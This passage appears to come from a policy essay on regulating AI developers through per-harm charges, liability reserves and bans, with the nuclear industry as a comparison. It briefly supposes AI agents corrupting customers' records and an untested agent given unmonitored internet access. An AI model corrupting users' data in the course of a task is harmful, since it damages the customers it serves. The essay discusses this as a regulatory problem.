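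The fine in Haifa was only about $3, so a larger one might have worked. Developers could also demand something in return for accepting a charge. Bessent complained in September that AI companies wanted a "liability shield" while warning of extinction, and refused to grant one. A law could guard against both dangers by stating that a reserve is no defence in court and does not limit victims' claims. Companies may still get such a limit, as the nuclear industry did with its liability cap.

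The legal scholar Robert Cooter argued in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that officials should set a price on conduct when they can estimate the harm it causes but don't know how much of the conduct is worthwhile, and forbid it when they can tell that it is wrong but can't estimate the harm.

By this test, a charge suits frequent, moderate harm. If AI agents corrupt customers' records at a known rate, a developer that must pay for each failure can work out for itself whether better testing or closer monitoring is cheaper. Some failures will remain because preventing them would cost more than the damage they cause, but money can compensate the victims.

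Catastrophes mostly fail the test. Nobody can estimate their probability well, but some conduct is plainly reckless, such as giving an untested agent unmonitored access to the internet. It would also be hard to set a sensible charge. A 1% yearly chance of $10 trillion in harm would justify a fee of $100 billion a year, more than three times what the $30 billion developer owns. Charging that much would amount to a ban. A $15 billion reserve would cost the owners $0.75 billion a year, less than 1% of the expected harm, and would let them continue.

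A ban needs a limit that officials can describe and enforce, and developers will go right up to that limit. Adding a charge can give them a reason to stay well below it. Nuclear regulation uses both. Operators must carry insurance, but buying more of it does not allow them to run a reactor without a working cooling system.
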